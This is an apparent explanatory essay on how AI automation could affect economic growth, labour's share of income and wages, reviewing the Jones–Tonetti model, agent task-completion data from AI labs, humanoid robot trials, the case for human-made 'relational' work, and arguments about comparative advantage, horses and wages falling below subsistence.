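| Human tasks dwindle but never run out | About 64% | Reaches 2.5% by 2075 and keeps rising slowly | Explodes before 2060 |

An explosion here means income becomes infinite at a definite date, which is possible only because the model has no physical limits. At the historical pace, income per person in 2060 is only 13% higher than it would be with constant growth. At the faster pace, growth exceeds 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Even then, labour keeps its share of income in the baseline, so wages grow almost as fast as output. Bottlenecks could therefore make workers rich even if AI advanced quickly.

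At the historical pace, the three futures look the same for about 75 years, even though labour's eventual share ranges from nothing to everything. Data from the next few decades might therefore not be enough to tell which future the economy is heading for. The model also assumes that every worker can do every human task equally well, so all workers earn the same wage. It therefore cannot represent a future in which a talented few take most of labour's share.

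The slow path is also less secure than it looks. In the baseline, every 1% of growth in total output pays for research that raises output per person by 0.95%. Growth would explode if that figure were above 1%, but because it is lower, growth eventually settles at 19% a year, though it gets there extremely slowly. The 0.95% depends on the long-run capital share, which the paper gives as 36%, but the paper's formula and listed parameters yield 41%. A 41% share would raise the 0.95% to about 1.1%, and growth would eventually explode, though still in the distant future. Jones and Tonetti mark the draft as preliminary, and the numbers are still changing. For growth in 2040 at the faster pace, the March version gives nearly 10%, and Jones's slides from May give 13%.

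### Would AI follow the old pattern?

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, accepts the model as a way to measure past automation but doubts its forecasts. All its parts would have been familiar to a growth economist ten years ago. In the model, each new idea improves machines at every task, whereas real companies would aim their research at the bottlenecks, because removing a bottleneck pays best. The model also does not distinguish ideas about AI from other ideas, so AI systems can speed up AI research only by raising output, which then pays for more research of every kind.

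Coey would add digital workers to the model, a stock of AI labour that grows with investment and does the same tasks as people. They could relieve the shortage of human labour that holds back output. He also suggests having people and machines do the hardest tasks together, which would help human workers because better machines would make them more productive at those tasks instead of replacing them. He concedes that proposing such extensions is far easier than building them.

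Jones and Tonetti's closest answer is their faster simulation, which they treat as the opposite extreme from the historical pace. It changes the speed of automation but not its breadth. Both simulations use the same ranking of tasks from easy to hard, which Jones and Tonetti fitted to the period from 1950 to 2023. In the faster one, machines still take on tasks one after another, but more quickly. A technology that learned many unrelated tasks at once would change the ranking.

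The model also leaves out new tasks, which Acemoglu and Johnson consider essential for workers to share in the gains. Jones and Tonetti treat a new kind of work as a new way to do an old task. Tilling the soil, for instance, is the same task whether farmers do it by hand, with an ox and plough, or with a satellite-guided tractor. This simplifies the mathematics, but it means the model cannot represent new occupations absorbing displaced workers.

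Jones also cites self-driving cars, which are still spreading more than 20 years after they succeeded in a 2005 race held by DARPA, the US military's research agency. He nevertheless expects AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020.

### If the last bottleneck is energy

The blogger Bayesian Investor heard Jones speak and replied in July 2026 that the remaining weak links need not be people. Jones and Tonetti list tasks that people will probably do for at least several decades: helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class, negotiating a delicate deal and playing professional sport. Bayesian Investor expects robots to be capable of general physical work by about 2030, and so expects machines to outperform people by then at any of these tasks that economic growth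 requires. Energy and similar inputs, rather than human labour, would then limit growth. On these assumptions, Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040.

This objection challenges the main premise of the case for human work. If robots could do everything that carers and electricians do while electricity remained scarce, the high returns would go to the owners of power stations rather than to workers, just as they would go to mine owners if minerals ran short. Jones and Tonetti's model cannot represent this outcome because its only inputs are people and machines.

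For a while, though, a shortage of energy could raise the demand for human workers. As long as robots can't build power stations and connect data centres, people have to, so scarce energy makes electricians more valuable. The disagreement is therefore mostly about when robots will be able to do ordinary physical work. Bayesian Investor agrees, and attributes almost all of the disagreement over growth to whether general-purpose robots arrive around 2030 or in the 2040s or later. He also notes that Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from recent AI.

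### What AI agents finish alone

AI research is a good place to look for weak links, since AI companies have a strong incentive to automate it and the best tools for doing so. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, estimates how often the company's agents complete researchers' tasks without human help. Between March and October, the rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

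Coding agents' success varied widely with the kind of work. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), between August and mid-October agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. If a project needed one task of each kind and the outcomes were independent, agents would complete both unaided about one time in five.

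The recent pace of automation is much harder to reconcile with the historical calibration. By Jones and Tonetti's measure, machines took over about 4% of the remaining human tasks in the computer industry each year. At OpenAI, the share of two-to-four-hour tasks that agents failed to complete alone fell from 77% to 54% in seven months, a 30% drop. The first measure covers an industry over thirty years, while the second covers tasks that one company's researchers chose to delegate. OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so some of the gain could come from better choices. Still, the gap is wide enough to support Coey's doubt about using the past forty years or more as a guide.

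Researchers at OpenAI still see judgement as a bottleneck that requires people. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that they complained about the agents' research judgement and credited people with the ideas they discussed from the development of the GPT-6 Astra model. But they said OpenAI's coding agent had helped produce key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, and one researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their edge in ideas. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team's staff to keep the agents for three months.

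Evidence from Anthropic allows a rough test of how much the remaining human work slows research. The company estimated that its Claude models led 26% of its AI research and development in August, weighted by how long the work would take people, up from under 1% in February. If Claude did that 26% without taking up anyone's time, and people did the rest at their old speed, the work could go at most 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (range 1.5 to 2.8), and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration.

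If METR is right, AI must be doing more than the simple calculation allows. Claude may also speed up the work that people still lead, which is the kind of cooperation Coey wants to add to the model. It may also have been leading more of the work by the time METR made its assessment. But benchmark progress is an imperfect measure of research output, METR did not run a controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative.

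### Robots at one station at a time

Physical work has changed less. Sellers (2026) reports in *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs* that shipments of humanoid robots quadrupled this year, but that most are still in laboratories and showrooms.

According to Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026), Chinese garment makers are testing robots from Aitu that pick up pieces of cloth and align them for sewing. With one product and one type of fabric, the robots separate the pieces correctly 97% of the time. Another company's robot taps holes in metal seat-belt parts in as little as 12.9 seconds, compared with about 18 seconds for a worker. These machines do one repetitive job each, and Aitu's general manager said they could not run a whole production flow without people.

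This is partly because errors compound. If making a garment took 20 handling steps and a robot succeeded at each one 97% of the time, it would get through all 20 without a mistake only 54% of the time, and a person would have to sort out the rest. In 潮新闻's *人形机器人进厂，效率只有人工3成？* (2026), a Chinese engineering professor names autonomy, stability and dealing with the unexpected as three unsolved problems. Even tightening a screw is hard for a humanoid robot, because the threads have to line up and some nuts are slightly the wrong size.

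In the same June article, Aitu's chief executive said his robots were 20–30% as efficient as a human worker. Slow robots can still be worth buying. A robot working around the clock at a quarter of human speed does three quarters as much in a day as a person does in an eight-hour shift, and Aitu estimates that its robot could pay for itself in about 18 months.

Robots are also beginning to work in places that are new to them. Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, reports a test by the American company Figure, whose robots tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds in 30 unfamiliar homes. They completed the whole task in 56% of trials, compared with 9% for a version trained without the company's dataset of human behaviour. Households would not accept a robot that failed almost half the time, but one dataset improved performance at several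 different chores at once. Jones and Tonetti's ranking of tasks leaves out this breadth of learning.

There are still very few robots compared with workers. China aims to be able to deploy roughly 10,000 humanoid robots by the end of 2026. If each did three quarters of a worker's job, they would do the work of 7,500 people. The world's garment industry alone employs more than 100 million. Robots would match the output of that workforce in about seven years if the number in use quadrupled every year, as shipments did in 2026, or in about fourteen years if it doubled every year.

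## The case that people will keep paying for people

A bottleneck protects human work only until machines get past it. In *What will be scarce?* (April 2026), Alex Imas argues that some work would survive even then, because buyers want a person to do it. He calls this the relational sector, meaning goods and services whose value depends partly on a person's involvement. He includes nurses, teachers, therapists, childcare workers, waiters, clergy and tailors, as well as artists.

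He begins with Starbucks, which automated more and more of its coffee-making to cut costs, then decided this was a mistake and hired more baristas per store. Its chief executive said handwritten notes on cups, ceramic cups and good seats had led customers to stay longer. The seats may have mattered more than the baristas, so the example illustrates the argument without proving it.

In this argument, automation makes standard goods cheap, which leaves people with more money to spend. As they get richer, they spend a growing share of it on relationships, status and things that other people can't have. A human maker is part of what they are buying, so a machine can't supply the same thing. Spending and jobs therefore move to relational work.

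Imas thinks that labour's share of income may well fall, but that relational work will remain a substantial part of rich economies and keep the share from reaching zero. He is less hopeful about developing countries that depend on making standard goods for rich ones.

### From farms to services

Structural change is economists' term for the movement of spending and workers from one sector to another. In 1900 about 40% of American workers were in farming, and today less than 2% are, although farms produce far more food. Food became cheap, but people can eat only so much. They spent the savings on manufactured goods and later on services, and workers moved into those sectors.

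Income elasticity is the percentage by which spending on something rises when income rises by 1% and prices stay the same. Anything with an elasticity above 1 takes up more of the budget as people get richer. Suppose a household's income doubles from $50,000 to $100,000. Its food spending rises from $6,000 to $8,000, an elasticity of about 0.4, so food's share of income falls from 12% to 8%. Its spending on restaurants, lessons and care rises from $10,000 to $25,000, an elasticity of about 1.3, so their share of income grows from 20% to 25%.

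Prices can push spending the same way. A haircut takes about as long as it did a century ago, but barbers' pay has to keep up with pay elsewhere or they will leave the trade, so haircuts become more expensive relative to factory goods. This effect is known as Baumol's cost disease. Imas, however, relies on a 2021 paper by Diego Comin, Danial Lashkari and Martí Mestieri, who estimated that rising incomes account for over 75% of structural change and relative prices for about a quarter. If they are right, spending could shift towards relational work even if automation advanced equally fast everywhere.

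The economist Joachim Hubmer found that richer households spend a larger fraction of their budgets on goods and services that take a lot of labour to produce. In 2022 the richest fifth of American households spent 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth overall, and more than 4.3 times as much on dining out, entertainment and education.

This history does not show whether people would pay for human work they did not need, because services grew while no machine could teach a class or cut hair. In the June 2026 interview with Patel, Trammell pointed out that, in a sense, nothing has yet been completely automated. Even in American computers and electronics, capital receives only about half of the value across the whole supply chain, and labour receives the rest. Former farmhands moved into jobs that machines could not do, whereas the future Imas describes requires buyers to choose a person even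 when a machine could do the work.

### What buyers pay for a human maker

Imas told Patel that his argument works only if "a human is not a horse". People who owned horses cared about the journey, so a car could replace the horse. Relational work survives only if buyers value the result less when a machine replaces the person. Imas said nobody has data showing which jobs meet this condition. He wants researchers to ask people how much they would pay for a fully automated service, and how much if a human still did one part of it.

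His own experiments began with exclusivity. In *Superiority-Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion*, Imas and Madarász (2024) found that people would pay roughly twice as much for a good when the experimenters barred others from acquiring it. This happened even though the experimenters chose whom to exclude at random and the buyers were anonymous, so they could not show off. In auctions, excluding some people increased expected revenue more than adding bidders did. But a taste for exclusivity does not by itself create jobs, since people can also satisfy it with a private beach or a medieval coin.

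Imas's experiment with Graelin Mandel found that exclusivity adds more value to human-made art than to AI-generated art. People bid for art prints that differed in how much AI had contributed. Being the only copy, rather than one of many, added 44% to the value of a human-made print but only 21% to that of an AI-generated one. In the interview two months later, Imas said the number of copies made no difference to the value of the AI print. That conflicts with the 21% figure, but in both accounts exclusivity adds more to human work.

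Surveys make the preference for human work look stronger than it is. In *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9% of respondents said they would pay more for human-made creative work. Abel and Johnson tested this with real stakes in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*. They gave 654 people a short story labelled as written by either a human or an AI. Readers who saw the AI label rated the story lower, but they were willing to give as much money and effort to finish it as those who saw the human label. According to Stuff (2025), almost 40% of participants said afterwards that they would have paid less for an AI story.

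In *Creative destruction*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) built a small computer-game market with 1,025 participants. Human designers improved a basic game by sending three rounds of instructions to an AI coding agent. In the AI-only version, a language model wrote a single instruction to the same agent and could not test the result. Buyers then stated the most they would pay to play the new game instead of the basic one, under rules that gave them no reason to misstate the amount. In the first study, they offered an average of 47 cents for the AI's games and 37 cents for people's. Professional designers and other creative workers did better than amateurs but worse than the AI.

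Some buyers knew whether a human or the AI had designed each game, and others did not. Across the studies, the AI's games were worth 6.8 cents more than the human designers' games when buyers did not know and 6.0 cents more when they did, a difference that chance could easily explain. Telling buyers that their money would go to the human designer also made no difference. The designers had expected to beat the AI, and most were proud of their games and enjoyed making them, so they would have been sorry to lose this work.

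Evidence from real markets is mixed. On CGTrader, a marketplace for 3D models, AI generated one in six of the models uploaded but accounted for only 2.6% of sales and $1 in every $90 of revenue (Fortune, 2026). If AI models make up the same share of the whole catalogue, each sold about an eighth as often as a human-made one, at about 40% of the price. The buyers include architects and game designers, who may have chosen human-made models to avoid faults rather than because a person made them. Goldberg and Lam studied an image marketplace that admitted AI art and concluded that buyers treat AI pictures as substitutes for human ones, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business.

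More AI work could make human work more attractive by contrast. In experiments described by Columbia Business School, people valued human-made art more highly when they compared it with AI art than when nobody mentioned AI. So far, the best evidence for a human premium comes from unique physical objects, and the best evidence against it comes from digital goods made by strangers. We can't infer much from either about nursing, teaching or childcare, which matter far more to Imas's forecast. Conlon and Schwardmann note that buyers might respond differently if they knew the maker.

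### How much people would have to spend on each other

Suppose machines do everything except relational work, with no human labour anywhere in their supply chains. Then

labour share = fraction of all spending that goes to relational services × fraction of that money that reaches workers

The second fraction is below 1 because a restaurant also pays for its building, ovens and food. The table shows how much of all spending would have to go to relational services:

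| Labour share to be kept | If workers receive 80% of the price | If workers receive 50% of the price |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 75% | Impossible |
| 30% | 38% | 60% |
| 10% | 13% | 20% |
| 5% | 6% | 10% |

Total spending includes investment. If a quarter of it went on machines built by other machines, consumers would have to spend every dollar on work done by people to keep the labour share at 60%, even in the more favourable column.

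Imas estimates that care, education, hospitality and similar fields employ nearly 50 million Americans, a little under a third of all workers. If those workers earned average pay, they would receive about 19% of national income today. Labour could keep roughly that share if every other job disappeared, but buyers kept spending the same fraction of their money on these services and insisted on people for all of them. That would fit Imas's modest claim, but the figure is optimistic because many of these jobs pay less than average and include tasks that customers would happily leave to a machine.

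Imas thinks a job can survive even if only part of it is relational. He told Patel that a doctor now spends much of the day on insurance forms and calls to drug companies. If machines did all that and patients still paid extra for a person to explain the diagnosis and offer support, he would count the doctor as a relational worker. But the doctor's pay would then depend only on how much patients would pay for that explanation and support.

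### If there are always new things to buy

Trammell takes the argument further than Imas before rejecting it. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), he supposes that a person's satisfaction depends on machine-made goods, K, and human services, L:

satisfaction = 10 × (1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

Machine-made goods can provide up to 10 units of satisfaction and human services at most 1, so this person has only a mild taste for human services. But the number of people is fixed while the number of machines grows. Once K is large, one more machine-made good adds almost no satisfaction, so its price collapses. The table's middle column shows spending on people when L stays at 1.

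| Quantity of machine-made goods | Share of spending on people, same kinds of goods | Share of spending on people, new kinds keep pace |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 5 | 52% | 2% |
| 10 | 99% | 1% |

The last column adds Trammell's main objection. Here the number of kinds of machine-made goods grows as fast as their total quantity, so people never have too much of any one kind. Each new kind is as satisfying as the first, and only a tiny share of spending ends up going to human work. The outcome depends on whether inventors, who may themselves be machines, can keep finding things that people want.

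Trammell expects human services to lose much of their share of spending once being human is the only advantage people have left. He compares them to Coca-Cola's original drink, which had over half of American soda sales in 1940 and has under a fifth today, although plenty of people still want that exact drink. Soda makers invented many rival drinks, which together satisfied enough of the demand to shrink its share.

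Trammell and Imas also disagree about whether the spending of today's rich shows how other people will spend as they get richer. Imas points out that billionaires still buy handmade clothes and hand-prepared food despite having plenty of cheap machine-made goods. Trammell replied in a comment on the essay that the rich seem to have spent more than the poor on things valued for their human maker ever since the Dark Ages. People are now hundreds of times richer than they were then, yet they still spend almost nothing on human performers. Nobody could predict the budget of an American with $40,000 a year from that of a medieval Englishman with 40 times the average income of his day, because so many of the things the American buys did not exist in the Middle Ages.

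Imas considers performers the wrong comparison. The American arts, entertainment and recreation sector accounts for only 1.1% of GDP, and its wages for less than 0.6%, while care and education are large sectors. If care and education count as relational work, spending on relational work has probably grown over the past century. But machines could not do that work at the time, so the growth does not show how much of the demand was for human company.

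Hubmer's research leaves the same question open. He found that richer people buy more labour-intensive things, but also that labour's share of American income fell as the country grew richer, because technology kept creating new uses for capital. Imas emphasises the shift in demand towards labour, while Trammell emphasises that the effect of technology outweighed it. Trammell told Patel that the future "could go either way", though he still expects labour's share to become negligible.

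Other things besides people will stay scarce. Trammell lists natural beaches, historical artefacts, minerals and cleared flight paths for private jets. He also expects heavy spending on contests such as wars, lawsuits and marketing, where each side needs more machines only because its rivals have more. Imas agrees that land, energy and compute may absorb a lot of income, and argues only that a substantial part will go to labour.

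### Imitation, time and changing tastes

A preference for human work helps human workers only if buyers can recognise it. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) analysed an online test in which more than 11,000 people judged whether humans or AI had made 50 pictures. People were 22 percentage points more likely to judge a picture human-made when it was their favourite. Even among those who most disliked AI art, between a third and two fifths of respondents chose an AI-generated favourite and believed a person had made it. The game buyers who did not know the designers could not tell human work from AI work either. They put the chance of a human designer at 59% for the AI's games and 58% for those by people.

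Online, then, customers could easily end up paying the premium for machines that pass as human. Reliable labels would help, and Imas lists "provenance certifiers" among the jobs of the future. Care and hospitality are safer for now, because customers can see who is serving them.

AI can also win customers without deceiving them. The Meaning Alignment Institute's *Baumol's Sawdust* describes a hypothetical therapist who charges $200 a session and competes with an app that costs $10 a month. People who try the app first may never learn what it lacks. The therapist then has to dilute her service or rely on a shrinking group of rich clients. Cost disease raises her relative price. Imas welcomes this effect as a source of jobs, but it also gives her clients a reason to leave.

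People seem less willing to pay for emotional support from AI than for other kinds of AI help. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a survey with about 2,400 usable answers on monthly payments, the median respondent would pay $8.99 a month for AI support at work but only $2 for mental health and emotional support. These are amounts people said they would pay for a new technology, and someone who would pay $2 for an app might not pay $200 for a therapist.

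Trammell points out that time is another constraint, since an evening at the theatre can't be spent on something else. If machines offered far better entertainment, people might skip the play even if the ticket were free, just as someone who prefers a driverless taxi would not take a slower ride with a driver to save the fare. Similarly, human cooking competes for limited appetite, and handmade furniture for limited space at home. On this view, people could stop buying human services even if they found them as appealing as before.

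Tastes may also change. Imas told Patel he often hears that people will eventually see an AI therapist as superior and stop missing human empathy. He countered that evolution favors people who feel strongly about dealing with other people, because they are more likely to find a partner and have children. Patel answered that this depends on how people reproduce in the future. Natural selection is also slow, while a generation that grew up with AI tutors and companions could change its habits within a few decades. Imas said he was raising a question rather than making a prediction.

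Trammell also expects legal protections to fade. Licensing rules and the insistence on human judges and jurors seem temporary to him, because political systems run by AI would outcompete others if they worked much better. People might also come to see human involvement as a defect, since one slow or unreliable person could hold up an otherwise automated process.

### Few buyers and many sellers

Patel raised a problem with any economy of people serving people. Workers such as baristas spend part of their pay on machine-made goods. Because machines buy nothing from workers, that money returns to the human economy mainly when the machines' owners buy human services.

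Suppose relational workers keep everything their customers pay, and spend half of it on one another and half on machine-made goods. Each dollar that owners spend on people then leads workers to spend 50 cents on one another, then 25 cents, and so on, for a total of $2 in labour income. If owners spend half their income on people, labour and capital each receive half of national income. If owners spend 10%, labour receives 17%, and if they spend 2%, labour receives less than 4%. Workers cannot raise labour's share by buying more machine-made goods, since that money goes to the owners.

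Status gives wealthy owners a reason to keep hiring people. Imas argues that people never stop wanting to stand above others, because status depends on comparison, so spending on it can keep growing long after they have enough of everything else. Ricardo similarly wanted landlords to spend their incomes on servants. Trammell replies that the rich can also compete by owning things, such as sports teams or rocket companies, or by having the largest fortune. Patel mentioned that Mark Zuckerberg hires martial arts instructors and dancers but keeps most of his wealth in Meta shares.

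If ownership were highly concentrated, relational work could mostly mean personal service to the rich. Imagine a million wealthy households that each spend $2 million a year on cooks, tutors, trainers, gardeners and musicians. With 20 million people in these jobs, average pay is $100,000. If another 40 million people lose their jobs elsewhere and join them, and total spending stays the same, average pay drops to about $33,000. One household can also enjoy only so much company, though it could still pay for human work it never sees, such as handwoven cloth. In Restrepo's model, pay also can't exceed the cost of the compute needed to do the job and make up for the missing human touch.

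The same services would feel very different to provide if most people could afford them. A teacher with thirty families as customers can lose one and carry on, so she is much freer to refuse a family's demands than a private tutor who depends on a single household. Imas predicts that buyers will want human work, but not how many buyers there will be.

Pay could also be very unequal among workers, because a singer can reach a billion listeners through recordings while a nurse can look after only a few patients at a time. Trammell warns that labour's share might stay noticeable only because of a few top entertainers. If labour received 10% of income and stars took half of that, everyone else would split 5%, a twelfth of the share American workers receive now. National income would have to grow twelvefold for their total pay to match what American workers earn today.

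Most of the jobs on Imas's list involve serving customers face to face, which limits how much of the market one person can take. Talent also doesn't guarantee an advantage over machines. Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment included hundreds of human game designers, and they found no group of stars whose games beat the AI's best. They caution that music and books, where a few famous names dominate, may work differently.

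## Can pay fall in absolute terms?

Economists who agree that labour's share of income will fall disagree about whether pay itself could fall so far that a full-time job no longer covered food and housing. Many who think it can't appeal to comparative advantage, the principle that two parties gain when each does the work for which it gives up least, even if one is better at everything.

### What comparative advantage leaves open

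Suppose a clinic has an AI system that can check 60 invoices an hour or interview 6 patients about their symptoms. Its receptionist is slower at both tasks and can check 4 invoices an hour or interview 2 patients. The clinic needs 2 interviews an hour.

| | Interviews | Invoices |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 2 | 40 |
| AI, with the receptionist checking invoices | 2 | 44 |
| AI, with the receptionist interviewing | 2 | 60 |

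The AI gives up checking 10 invoices for each interview it does, while the receptionist gives up only 2, so interviewing is her comparative advantage. Each hour she interviews frees the AI to check 20 more invoices, five times as many as she could check herself.

If checking an invoice is worth $1, the clinic can pay her up to $20 an hour. Now suppose AI systems become so cheap that anyone can rent one for $6 an hour. Checking an invoice then costs 10 cents, and no clinic will pay more than $2 for an hour of interviews, because the 20 minutes of AI time she saves costs only $2. She still has the same comparative advantage and a job, but she can live on $2 an hour only if food prices and rents have also fallen by about nine tenths.

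The principle of comparative advantage doesn't settle whether pay can fall in absolute terms. Econlib's *ai and comparative advantage* points out that it also doesn't determine how the two sides divide the gains from working together. According to *on comparative advantage and agi*, no economic law guarantees a job for everyone who wants one, or pay above any particular level.

Within a firm, comparative advantage may not even secure a person's job. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) proves that a firm can minimise its costs by giving AI a step that people do more cheaply, because the cost of a step depends on who does the steps around it. Suppose a person does the middle step of a process for $2 and an AI system does it for $3. If AI does the steps on either side, and each handover between machine and person costs $1, using the person costs $4 in total, which is $1 more than using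 AI.

*Organizing Intelligence* (2026) gives a more hopeful result, though pay can still fall. In its model, a person can earn more than an AI system that is far better in every field if the person is sufficiently better at coordinating others. In one simulation, AI systems grow more competent while people keep their advantage in coordination. People whose strength is production lose their jobs. Those whose strength is coordination stay employed by moving into teams of AI systems, but wages fall for both groups.

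### What happened to the horses

Horses also had a comparative advantage, yet their numbers in the United States had fallen by 85% by 1960. The economist Wassily Leontief warned in 1966 that workers might go the same way. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* finds that, for centuries, new technology had been good for horses. A horse towing a canal boat could move 50 times as much as one pulling a cart, and cheaper transport brought more goods to move. Railways then destroyed the long-distance coach trade. Liverpool and Manchester had 29 daily coaches between them in early 1830 and one by 1833. But passengers and freight still had to get to the station, and the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901.

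Tractors and lorries eventually replaced horses at nearly every task, whereas trains had replaced them at only one. In the essay's example, a tractor can plough 5 acres or do 50 ton-miles of haulage in a day, and a horse can plough 1 acre or do 5 ton-miles. A horse that ploughs one acre therefore frees the tractor for 10 ton-miles of haulage. The farmer keeps the horse only if that haulage earns more than the horse's upkeep. The price of hay halved between 1910 and 1930, which lowered the upkeep, but the essay suggests that shelter, veterinary care and the farmer's time did not get cheaper in the same way.

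Tabarrok (2025), in *What About The Horses?*, gives several reasons to expect people to fare better than horses did. He argues that engines were close to perfect substitutes for horses because they were better at everything by about the same factor, while AI systems are much better than people at some tasks and only slightly better at others. This contrast is doubtful. The tractor in the example is five times as good as a horse at ploughing and ten times as good at haulage, and horses could feed themselves and find their own way home, which tractors could not. Engines replaced horses even though they were imperfect substitutes.

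His stronger argument is that people can use new technology, such as tractors, that horses can't. Food is cheap, but a farmer still earns a good living because machines let one farmer grow so much of it. Horses did benefit from better technology, though, as long as people kept inventing things like canals for them to work with. Whether the comparison holds depends on whether inventors and investors will keep improving the tools that make people productive once machines can work without people. Tabarrok himself worries about a future in which fairly expensive robots of roughly human intelligence replace many workers without speeding up progress elsewhere.

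Another difference is that the number of horses depended on the market, as the economist Herbert Simon observed in 1965, because owners stopped breeding unprofitable animals. The human population won't shrink in the same way when employers need fewer workers, so weak demand would lower pay instead. The supply of AI workers can also grow very quickly. One of Tabarrok's readers estimates that a new human worker takes about 20 years and $300,000 to produce, and a new AI worker about 20 minutes.

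### Workers who outnumber the land

Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, builds his argument on this difference in supply. He treats AI systems that can do every job as additional workers. Output is then

output = A × L^a × K^b × W^c

where L is the number of workers, human and AI, K is capital, W is land and anything else that investment can't expand, and A is the level of technology. The exponents add up to 1 and give each input's share of income, so the wage is a × output ÷ L.

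Suppose labour earns 60% of income, capital 35% and land 5%. Natural resources earn about that 5% share worldwide today. The table shows what happens as the number of AI workers grows. The last column follows from the same function, because rent per acre is c × output ÷ W.

| Workers | Capital | Technology | Wage, in goods | Land an hour's pay can rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| × 100 | × 1 | × 1 | × 0.16 | × 0.01 |
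| × 100 | × 100 | × 1 | × 0.79 | × 0.01 |
| × 1,000,000 | × 1,000,000 | × 1 | × 0.50 | × 0.000001 |
| × 1,000,000 | × 1,000,000 | × 4 | × 2.0 | × 0.000001 |

The first row is Barnett's short-term worry that AI workers could multiply much faster than the factories, roads and equipment they use, so that each additional worker adds little. The world's computing power doubles every few years, for example, while doubling the American railway network would be a huge project. But AI could also help build that infrastructure and speed up invention, so he thinks wages may well rise for many years.

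He expects invention to run out in the long term. If technology improved by just 1% a year for 30,000 years, productivity would rise by a factor of about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress slows, adding workers and capital to a fixed amount of land lowers wages, as it did for most of history before the Industrial Revolution.

In those earlier centuries, the cost of survival set a floor on wages. When pay fell below it, some workers died, and the shortage pushed pay back up. AI systems would remove that floor, because their number would keep growing as long as each one's output covered its running costs. If a person needs 100 watts to live and a machine can do the same work on 10, competition can push pay down to the price of 10 watts.

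Barnett guesses a 1 in 3 chance that wages will fall below subsistence within 20 years and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. He doesn't conclude that people would starve, since they could have other income.

The table weakens his case for pay measured in goods but strengthens it for pay measured in land. When land earns only 5% of income, a hundredfold increase in workers and capital lowers the average wage in goods by only a fifth, and modest technical progress would make up for that. Expanding the workforce that much would also take about 100,000 times today's computing power, even on the low estimate for the brain. Pay measured in land, however, falls proportionally as the number of workers grows, and better technology doesn't help because it raises rents as much as wages. People could then be unable to afford food and housing even while their pay bought more of everything else. This might not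 happen if food came to need much less land, or if machines mostly used deserts and other places where nobody farms or lives.

### Workers who lose their tools

*The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages* (Trammell, 2025) sets out which assumptions produce falling pay. Trammell compares cases by how easily machines replace people and by returns to scale. Returns are constant if doubling labour and capital doubles output, and decreasing if it less than doubles output, as happens when land is scarce.

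His simplest examples give very different results for the same number of machines. Suppose there are 99 machine workers for every person:

| Machines and people | Returns to scale | Wage, compared with no machines |
|---|---|---|
| Good but imperfect substitutes | Constant | × 11 |
| Perfect substitutes | Constant | × 1 |
| Perfect substitutes | Decreasing | × 0.1 |

In the last row, output is the square root of the total number of workers, which means land and other fixed inputs earn half of all income. If they earned 5%, as they do today, the wage would fall only to 0.79 of its former level.

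Trammell thinks many people overlook the need for decreasing returns when they ask who would hire them if a robot could do the same work for a kilowatt-hour of electricity. If that electricity can produce as much as a worker, both the electricity and the worker are valuable. The expectation that robots would make workers not worth hiring is right for a single occupation, where many robots lower the price of the work, but it does not automatically extend to the whole economy.

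Barnett replied that these were almost exactly the conditions he had described, and he finds them fairly plausible. But Trammell notes that natural resources earn a small share of income, so constant returns are a reasonable approximation for an economy not too different from today's. The two agree on the theory but differ about how far and how soon the economy will move away from current conditions.

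Trammell added that he might be the more pessimistic of the two, because pay can also fall without scarce land. Suppose capital can either equip workers or go into machines that produce things on their own. Investors move capital between these uses until both earn the same return. If the machines that work alone become four times as productive, investors move capital out of workers' equipment until what remains also earns four times its former return. If capital earns a third of income where people work, each worker ends up with an eighth of the equipment and half the pay they had before.

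Technology that makes people more productive can keep pay from falling. In the example, workers would have to become about 1.6 times as productive with the same equipment for pay to hold steady while the machines improved fourfold. The horse essay's follow-up reply to readers gives an equivalent condition. In that model, human pay eventually falls below subsistence if the technology people use improves by 1–2% a year and robots improve by 10% or more.

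### Why better technology usually raises pay

*Robot Arithmetic* (Caselli and Manning, 2017) reaches the opposite conclusion by assuming that investors supply any amount of capital at a constant interest rate. It also assumes competitive markets and constant returns to scale. With only one kind of labour, no improvement in technology can then lower wages, whether the technology helps workers or replaces them.

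Someone must receive the extra output that better technology makes possible. Investors in new capital earn only the return they need to supply it. Owners of existing capital can't gain either, unless machines become more expensive. The extra output therefore goes to workers, whose labour is the only input in fixed supply.

Simon had already found the core of this result in his 1965 book, as Digitopoly's *an old result on automation and wages* (2019) explains. His reasoning is easy to follow with numbers. Suppose a product sells for $1 and takes 0.03 hours of labour at $20 an hour, which costs 60 cents, plus 40 cents of capital. A new method needs only 0.01 hours of labour but 60 cents of capital. At the old wage it costs 80 cents, so firms that adopt it make a profit, expand and compete for workers until the profit is gone:

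| | Labour needed | Cost of capital | Wage when profit is gone | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old method | 0.03 hours | $0.40 | $20 | 60% |
| New method | 0.01 hours | $0.60 | $40 | 40% |
| New method, capital 40% dearer | 0.01 hours | $0.84 | $16 | 16% |

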